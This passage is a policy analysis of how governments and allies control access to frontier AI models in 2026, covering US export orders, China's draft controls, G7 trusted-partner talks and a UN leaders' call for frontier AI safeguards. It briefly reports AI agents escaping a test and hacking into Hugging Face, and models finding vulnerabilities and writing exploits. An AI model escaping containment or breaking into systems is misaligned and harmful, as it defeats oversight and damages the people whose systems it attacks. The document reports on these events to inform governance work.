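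China's commerce ministry opposed the rule because it extended American jurisdiction abroad and obstructed trade between China and third countries. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) that the ministry also cited complaints from American technology companies that officials had drafted the measures hastily and were overregulating the sector.

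The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Even if it had still been in force a year later, it would not have stopped foreigners from using the hosted versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Bans that developers impose themselves

Developers can also refuse foreign customers before any law requires it. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not offer its service, such as China. The ban applies wherever these companies operate. Anthropic argued that such firms may have to share data with their home government or cooperate with its intelligence services.

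Ownership is a better test than location for restricting Chinese companies' access. If Anthropic only blocked customers in China, a Chinese company could sign up through an office in Singapore. An ownership test blocks that office because its parent company is Chinese. It is also much narrower than the June order, since a Chinese citizen who works for a German company can still use the service. Anthropic can check who owns a business customer more easily than it can check the citizenship of everyone who uses that customer's account.

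Enforcing these bans can create new problems. The News International reports that a developer found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained code to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab. Anthropic said it had added the code in March 2026 to combat distillation and would remove it. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool starting 10 July.

The prospect of a law can also lead a company to restrict whom it sells to. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, has told buyers that it won't sell to those who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Nvidia also warned that the House bill on remote access could expose both it and its buyers to legal action.

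Company bans are quick and raise few of the legal questions that surrounded Lutnick's letter, because a company can generally choose its customers. Supporters of national control still think these bans are too weak, because a company can relax its ban when it needs the revenue, and a customer refused by one company can try a competitor.

### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the June order, US officials restricted another model without issuing an order. According to The News International, they asked OpenAI to begin with a preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners because, like Mythos, it could find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced at the end of June that it had consulted US authorities and postponed the full release. *China limits overseas AI access*, by Aliyeva, reports that a small group of approved partners would have access while OpenAI finished additional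 security measures, though it gives the model's name as GPT-5. The News International reported in an early July headline that the public release would follow that Thursday.

This was a much less disruptive way to exercise national control. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, so a delay of a couple of weeks did customers little harm. As with Lutnick's list of approved organisations, the company did not have to check anyone's citizenship.

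It is difficult to say how voluntary the arrangement was. OpenAI agreed to it while two of Anthropic's models were offline under threat of criminal penalties, and it must have known that Commerce could send it a similar letter. A government request was harder to refuse in those circumstances than it would have been a month earlier. A request also leaves less of a public record than an order, so outsiders can't easily judge whether officials asked for too much.

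### The Remote Access Security Act

In the dispute over the June order, the government's weakest legal claim was that using a hosted model counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove the need for that claim by letting BIS regulate remote access as an activity separate from exporting. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise (2026) in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*.

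Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they cannot buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, calls the current situation a "dangerous loophole". But the bill refers to any "item" under American export jurisdiction, a term that in export law covers software and technology as well as goods. Commerce could therefore argue that the bill applies to a hosted model.

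The House text of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* counts access as remote only if a foreign person reaches the item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Someone in São Paulo who sends requests to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia would meet the first requirement, and the Secretary would decide whether the use could pose such a risk.

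The definition would also cover a Canadian programmer in Seattle, because it depends on the distance between the user and the machine and does not require anything to cross a border. A developer would still have to work out which of its American customers' employees are foreign, the same problem that led Anthropic to shut down both models for everyone. Commerce could avoid this by restricting only named companies or countries, but the definition does not require it to.

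The bill gives Congress little control over how Commerce uses the power. The department would have to keep one committee in each chamber informed about any regulations it plans, including the risk they address, how they address it and their likely effect on the economy, but it would not need the committees' approval. Because this duty applies to regulations, Commerce could plausibly say that it does not cover an "is informed" letter to one company.

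The Senate had still not passed the bill by early December 2026, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Elizabeth Warren will probably chair the Senate committee responsible for it by then, now that the Democrats have won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). Warren has sponsored a separate bill to give Congress a larger role in export-control decisions, so she may want more than a duty to keep committees informed.

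BIS has meanwhile acted without the new law, issuing an interim final rule on 16 November to tighten controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Mint. Mint does not mention hosted models in its account of the rule, so the bill may matter more for them than its supporters' speeches suggest.

### China's planned limits

Beijing began considering its own limits around the time of the June order. On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China interprets the talks as a response to Washington's control over models such as Mythos, and thinks Beijing wants similar control.

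Outlook India says the proposed limits on access could have applied to both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Officials also suggested making the theft or leak of a model an offence under national-security law, and discussed stricter limits on who could invest in Chinese AI startups.

Such limits would hurt Chinese companies, which gained users abroad by publishing good models that cost less than American ones. A licence requirement would put that at risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told The News International that China would have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous. He saw Beijing as being in the position Washington had been in over the previous few months.

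The plan that the ministry published on 16 October was milder about foreign users. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an international law firm, sets out what it would ban, what it would license and what it would leave alone. The main entries on models and cyber tools are these:

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Export banned | AI tools that generate malicious code, meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; high-performance agents for such settings; models trained on the most sensitive national data |
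| Licence required | Weights, source code and architecture of models that pass a test of size or ranking; tools for finding vulnerabilities that meet set benchmarks; models trained on "important data" |
| Outside the controls | Technology that is already public; use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a light version on a user's device |

A model needs a licence if it meets any one of the size and ranking tests. The first is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the same as in the rescinded American rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much computation.

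The second test, at least 2 trillion parameters, already covers several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. It suits Chinese developers' methods better because many of them save computation by building very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task, so the amount of computation can understate a model's capability. A developer could still avoid the test by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

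The last test covers models in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage. The draft does not name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that different rankings often disagree. A cheap model could need a licence because it is popular, even if it is not especially powerful.

Companies would still have ways to publish their weights. Exports that involve open-source development could qualify for automatic licensing, which lets them go ahead once the company has registered, according to Global Times. The ministry could still learn what a company plans to publish, and it might refuse an automatic license for a particular model. ChinaTalk notes that companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because technology that is already public is exempt.

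The draft does almost the opposite of Lutnick's order, since it controls the weights but doesn't restrict hosted use. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, which would explain the difference. A company that runs its model on its own servers can earn money from foreign users without handing over the technology. Exempting online access would make little sense if the main fear were that a foreign user might use the model to attack something.

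The Chinese government also cares who owns AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to undo the deal. According to ChinaTalk, similar deals would need an export licence under the draft, even if the startup had moved abroad.

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and Akin was still describing the measures as proposals on 20 November. But one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and to register any exports already under way.

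### Which models and users it would leave free

The argument from denial justifies control only over models that would give a rival something it can't get elsewhere, and most models wouldn't. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models stayed available. Commerce had no obvious reason to restrict them, since rivals had similar models or soon would. China's exemption for public technology follows the same logic.

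The argument is about foreign states and those who might pass a model to them, so it gives no reason to restrict a country's own citizens. It also gives little reason to restrict a foreign nurse who wants help with a rota, unless officials cannot distinguish her account from an intelligence officer's. Lutnick's exemption for the foreign employees of approved organisations suggests that he accepted this once there was a practical way to make exceptions. A ban on every foreign person may be defensible for a few days while officials find a better method, but is much harder to defend as a permanent rule.

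Controls should also end when the country loses its lead. Fixed thresholds are poorly suited to this. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If other companies do the same, a threshold of 2 trillion will soon cover ordinary products. A top-ten test would always leave the government with something to control, even if none of the ten models were dangerous or all of them had equally good foreign competitors.

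A capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance at which a duty begins, fits the argument better. China's draft includes something similar in its entries on malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. But if Carlini and colleagues are right that these skills come from general progress in coding and reasoning, a threshold for them will eventually cover most good general-purpose models. Officials would then have to keep raising it as rivals caught up, or accept that the control no longer protected a lead.

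That problem had already come up in the dispute over Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code, denying foreigners that ability gained the United States no time. In that case, the order could have protected a lead only in other things Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and Commerce never published evidence of what those were.

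## The case for sharing access among allies

Lutnick's order treated a power company in Germany the same as a Chinese intelligence service. People who take a middle position between national control and universal rules think that was its main fault. They want the United States to keep frontier models from adversaries but share them with friendly countries, and write the rules with those countries.

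Supporters of sharing argue that allies depend on one another's computers. An American bank that has repaired all its own software can still lose money when someone breaks into the German bank it trades with, so it benefits if the German bank can search for flaws with an equally good model. Supporters also argue that sharing would help keep China behind. Sources at the June talks told The National (2026) that countries worried about China catching up should set up trusted partners to "exchange innovations". An ally that can count on American models also has less reason to turn to Chinese ones.

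### The trusted-partner plan at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, just after Anthropic had switched off its models. *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that representatives of several countries discussed wider access at the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick. Diplomats described a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and one said the partners could be countries or companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

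Washington could give access to whole countries or to individual companies. If it gave access to France, any French hospital or bank could presumably use the models, and the French government would have to keep unsuitable customers out. If it gave access to companies, American officials would vet each one and could remove it without a formal dispute with its government. Lutnick chose to approve individual organisations when he eased the order on 26 June, but the ones he approved were American.

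On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. The lunch was closed to the press, so the accounts come from participants and their companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, citing CNBC's anonymous sources, reports that Amodei and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both proposed a coalition led by the United States. Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, meaning use under controlled conditions, and to trade chips and critical components without China. He made this proposal five days after the US government had forced his products offline. Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes him urging the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

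Altman proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the idea was for democratic countries to work together under American leadership. Such a forum could in principle include China, however. Lehane said that creating standards could be a path to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The basic bargain of the allied position is that countries accept common rules in return for access to the models.

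The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. President Emmanuel Macron of France was more insistent about access. He told reporters that he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American firms could lose value if they suddenly cut customers off, Newsday (2026) reports. He reasoned that nobody would pay for American models that might be switched off at any moment, according to The Indian Express. The European Commission objected to any control that discriminated against trusted partners. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that he would challenge anyone "to find a more trusted partner than Europe". The other G7 countries also had their own AI companies at the lunch, which the G7 Research Group takes as a sign that they wanted technological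 sovereignty as well as access.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, but G7 leaders asked finance officials and regulators to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability and jobs. They also explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. The article adds that Macron expected several democratic powers to start building a platform for cooperation in the coming months. Macron also expected progress on access within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

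### What has come of the plan

Foreign customers got Fable 5 back two weeks later, but only because Lutnick withdrew the order. Allies had not won any right to access, and no trusted-partner agreement seems to have become public since. The withdrawal probably removed most of the urgency to reach one.

Britain then learned that its access to American models was not guaranteed. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By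 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain benefited from the reversal, but it had no agreement to invoke when access stopped, and it still has none if the White House makes the request again.

Allies have made more progress on securing what developers need to build models. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". By the summer of 2026, the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

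On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks behind it. They will also set up working groups. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration does not appear to promise any member access to a closed American model.

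Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Canada's omission is surprising, since Carney had backed American leadership at Évian. The June list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also omits France and Italy, except through the European Union, but includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. A group that needs minerals, money and energy for data centres has good reasons to admit those three, but they are weaker reasons for trusting a government with a model that can write exploits. If Washington used this list to decide who gets access to models, it would be choosing partners by the wrong criteria.

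### Why a club can hold together

An example with made-up numbers shows why states find it hard to cooperate against a shared danger. Suppose 20 countries could follow common safety rules for AI. Each country that follows them gives up 10 units of benefit and lowers the risk to all 20, itself included, by an amount worth 1 unit to each. If every country complies, each gives up 10 and gains 20. But a country that quits regains 10 and loses only 1, because the other 19 still protect it. Every country can reason this way, so a universal treaty without penalties tends to lose its members or to require very little of them.

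A club adds a benefit that only members get. If access to a closed frontier model is worth 12 units, a country that quits saves 10 but loses 13, so it stays. Going without the model is the penalty for staying out. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar argument about climate policy in 2015. In his model, coalitions that didn't penalize outsiders cut emissions very little, while a fairly small tariff on outsiders' goods could sustain a large coalition that cut them much further.

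The arithmetic also shows how an AI club could fail. If a member sees only an even chance of having access when it needs it, the access is worth about 6 units instead of 12. The member would then save 10 units by quitting and lose only 7. This makes Macron's complaint about the light switch a serious one, because unreliable access may not be enough to keep members in. Good open-weight models also weaken the club, because access to a closed model is worth less to a country that can download something nearly as good. Access is also worth little to a country with strong models of its own, so the club is unlikely to attract China.

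### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and ran it for most of the Cold War. It met in Paris, operated without a treaty, and eventually had 17 members. Members kept common lists of controlled goods, and a government that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive item needed the others' consent.

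The United States gave other countries reasons to cooperate. A 1951 law threatened to end American aid to governments that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s, Washington also offered easier licensing to neutral countries that adopted similar controls. That offer is close to the bargain Lehane described.

CoCom lasted until 1994 and probably slowed Soviet progress in fields such as computing, but some restricted technology still reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold advanced milling machines to a Soviet shipyard after telling Japanese officials they were simpler models. A Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, although some experts thought Soviet submarines had started getting quieter earlier. Congress punished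 companies from both Japan and Norway, even though both countries were firm allies of the United States.

American officials had a similar worry about the South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. Every country that joins a sharing arrangement brings in companies that the other members can't supervise. Allies can limit the damage by sharing only hosted access, which the developer can cut off.

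CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser. It began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42, but China is not a member. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and technologies, but each government decides on its own exports and none can veto another's sale. Adding an item to the list requires consensus, which has let Russia hold up changes since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

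Some members have responded by forming something more like a club. In September 2024 the United States imposed new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but let exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. A country could qualify by changing its own law, without a treaty.

In 2013, Wassenaar members also added hacking tools to their export control list, covering products for creating and operating "intrusion software". Security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from sharing details of a flaw with colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Allies would find this problem harder to solve if they drew up a common list of AI models, because the same model can do both permitted and forbidden work.

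### Who would hold the authority

CoCom's members could block one another's exceptions. The two best-known American proposals for testing frontier models would give foreign governments much less power.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over these models for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.

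Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

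Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. Developers would have to submit models above a computation threshold to outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an earlier OpenAI proposal would not let the evaluator block anything.

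| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the tests | The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | The government, for the four listed risks |
| Foreign developers | The same tests for frontier models from any country | The essay does not say; allied governments would coordinate their own rules |
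| Foreign users | Their governments get no stated role in decisions | Their governments keep authority at home but get no stated role in American decisions |

In both plans, a decision in the United States could determine what foreigners get to use. In aviation, other countries have their own regulators, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes many of them grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the FAA did. A foreign AI regulator could likewise refuse an American model it thought unsafe. But it couldn't make an American company supply one, and the allies at Évian were worried about supply.

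Amodei's answer is the coalition he described at the lunch. His essay says members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety tests and help defend one another. They would also have to reject the use of AI for repression. He wants to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so until, ideally, the whole world joins. The Decoder calls this Cold War logic, which is fair, although CoCom never aimed to admit the Soviet Union. Hassabis hopes the body he proposes would be a starting point for international standards, but he does not explain how other governments would get a say in them.

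Neither plan would necessarily have protected foreign users in June. TechCentral, a South African outlet, argues that a standards body would leave the government's export-control powers intact, so officials could still shut off a model that had passed every test. It also notes that African governments would have no say in a body that could decide which models reach them. Allies would probably gain more from a binding promise of notice before any cut-off, with time for existing users to switch, than from a seat on a technical board.

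The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's plan within a day. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering their own self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies originally wanted federal oversight.

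Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, has argued that international standards bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried penalties, according to TechCentral. If compliance is voluntary, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA fits his argument because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A body that AI companies could leave whenever they liked would have little in common with FINRA.

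### China outside the club

Hassabis wants to test frontier models from every country, but he doesn't say how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. The later requirement to pass the tests before entering the US market would matter to a company that wanted American customers, but much less to one that publishes its weights, because people in other countries could still download the model.

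Supporters of the club can reply that they don't need China's consent if they can keep China behind. In an analysis of where the AI race might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The summer 2026 estimate of the lead was about seven months. Securing the longer lead would require help from allies, since Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment in advanced chip factories and South Korean companies make much of the memory. These countries can bargain with Washington over chips in a way that they can't over access to models. The case for a club is therefore stronger for chips, and allies may do best to ask for dependable access to models in return for enforcing the chip controls.

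The allied group could make it harder to reach any agreement with Beijing. Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration pledged to protect technology that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. A source told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text does not single out China (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*), but the Chinese foreign ministry still criticised closed and exclusive groupings.

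The United States and China were still holding talks. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to use that week's summit in Shenzhen to work out how they could warn each other about AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. In September, he and China's vice premier had discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating when the ten allies signed their declaration.

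## The case for rules agreed by all states

A group of allies can keep its rivals behind in AI, but a dangerous model built outside the group can still harm its members. Supporters of universal rules want every state, including rivals, to accept the same limits on frontier models. They argue that governments acting separately will do too little, even if they all want to be safe.

Many people who build the models agree. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement about automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of this research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not a pause, and said that every company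 and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

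### Why each state waits for the others

In a hypothetical world of ten equal states, each can adopt a safeguard, such as strict rules on how developers contain a model while they test it. A state that adopts the safeguard loses 3 units to delays and extra computing, and every state, including the adopter, gains 1 unit of protection.

A state that acts alone gives up 3 units and gets 1, so it loses 2. If all ten act, each gives up 3 and gets 10, a gain of 7. But each state is 2 units better off doing nothing, whatever the others do, so it is tempted to leave the work to them, like the 20 countries in the earlier club example. A treaty can help because each state agrees to act only if the others do.

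Now suppose one state has more to lose and receives 4 of the 10 units that each safeguard produces. The other nine share the remaining 6, or about 0.7 each.

| | Ten equal states | One state receives 4 of the 10 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state acts alone | It loses 2 | The large state gains 1; a small state would lose about 2.3 |
| All ten act | Each gains 7 | The large state gains 37; each small state gains about 3.7 |

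The large state will adopt the safeguard without a treaty, because the safeguard costs it 3 and brings it a benefit of 4. A state will adopt a safeguard on its own when its share of the benefit exceeds the cost. The United States has many banks, hospitals and data centres to protect, so it has good reason to make its developers contain their models whatever China does. Cheap safeguards don't need a treaty either. If the cost fell below 1, each of the ten equal states would adopt the safeguard for its own sake.

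The large state still wants the others to act, since each safeguard they adopt is worth 4 to it. It could pay a small state's entire cost of 3 and have a net gain of 1. A powerful state can therefore gain by offering poorer ones something in return for their cooperation.

The example assumes that protection adds up evenly, so that nine safeguards out of ten give nine tenths of the benefit. But if one careless state could release a model that spreads everywhere, the other nine safeguards might be worth very little. Suppose each state gets its 10 units only if all ten act. A state that quits then saves 3 units and loses 10, so it has no reason to cheat, but it also has no reason to start until it trusts the other nine to act. These states would need reliable checks on one another more than penalties.

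The example also leaves out rival states. A state that slows its own developers may lose ground to a rival, which makes acting alone even less attractive. A common limit avoids that loss, but the leading state gives up a chance to extend its lead.

Perhaps the most important omission is that governments disagree about the numbers. A government that thinks each safeguard brings it only 0.1 would expect to give up 3 and gain 1 even if everyone took part, so it would reject a treaty that every other state was certain to keep. Donald Trump's position in September 2026 seems closer to this than to free-riding. He vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A promise that China will adopt the safeguards too won't persuade someone who thinks the safeguards themselves are the main danger.

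### The 22 leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for common rules at the United Nations in New York. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. In the best-known case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports.

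The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
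- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The call is not binding, although The Jakarta Post describes these measures as binding. The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies, but only a law could force a company that refuses. They ask UN members only to explore the idea of the new institution. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call creates no UN agency or global testing regime and names no technical thresholds.

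The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some press reports count 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and foreign ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these governments are also pursuing the allied approach. Mark Carney had backed an American-led coalition at Évian, and Kazakhstan and the Emirates belong to Pax Silica. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. A small state has little choice but to seek such cooperation, since most of its protection depends on what larger states do.

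The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. American and Chinese developers build most of the strongest models, so the signatories were largely asking for limits on other countries' companies. The call stayed open for endorsement, but the press does not seem to have reported that any of the six has joined since.

Britain and France had plans of their own. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. An agreement among its members would leave out most states, but it could bind those with the most important developers. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*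 (2026) suggested that the absent countries might prefer to start an initiative rather than just sign one.

On 9 November Macron's office, the Élysée, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call as part of its groundwork. The Government of the Netherlands' version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China were absent again, as were Google, Meta and every Chinese developer.

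The signatories in Paris were more specific about what developers should do. The companies promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reporting, the parties agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, and the wording of these commitments supports that complaint.

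AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected to the September call for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the European Union and the US government could act immediately by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while still pursuing a treaty, and it would probably produce results sooner. But it would have less effect on companies outside European and American jurisdiction, and it depends on a US administration that opposes most AI safety measures.

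### Consultation at capability thresholds

The September call's most original idea is that someone should convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The text leaves the procedure open, but states could base it on a test that the UK AI Security Institute already runs. For example, they could have agreed before April to meet if any model finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in April, which would have triggered a meeting.

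Someone would first have to tell the international body what a model can do. The developer usually knows this before anyone else, but it may prefer not to disclose it. Its government could require it to report, and then pass the result to the body. Independent evaluators could also notify the body. Amodei has proposed that companies give such evaluators access like that of employees, which would make it hard to hide a model's capabilities from them.

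The body would then have to decide whom to convene. A meeting of all 193 UN members would be slow and poorly suited to discussing how a power grid could be attacked. A smaller standing group could include the states with frontier developers and a few others from each region. The full membership might receive a warning that left out the technical details.

Even without a veto over the model, such a group could warn banks and utilities, arrange access for defenders in countries that had none, agree on the safeguards a model of that strength needs before release, or ask the developer to wait. Notice alone would have helped the foreign policymakers who had so many questions about Mythos Preview in April. A veto would make the group more powerful, but the United States and China would then have a reason to stay out.

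The group would have to work quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result about a month later, so a six-week consultation begun after the first result would still have been under way when the second model appeared.

States already have a similar arrangement for epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The organisation's director-general can then convene experts, declare an emergency and issue non-binding recommendations. The system has helped spread warnings, but governments have sometimes reported late because they feared restrictions on travel and trade. A government with a new frontier model would have a similar reason for delay, because rivals would learn from the notice how strong the model is and might then try to steal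 it.

The leaders' call leaves out many details, including who would measure a model and how certain the result must be. Suppose the threshold is one success in ten attempts at the simulation. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so it would often pass as safe by luck. More attempts would reduce that problem but take longer.

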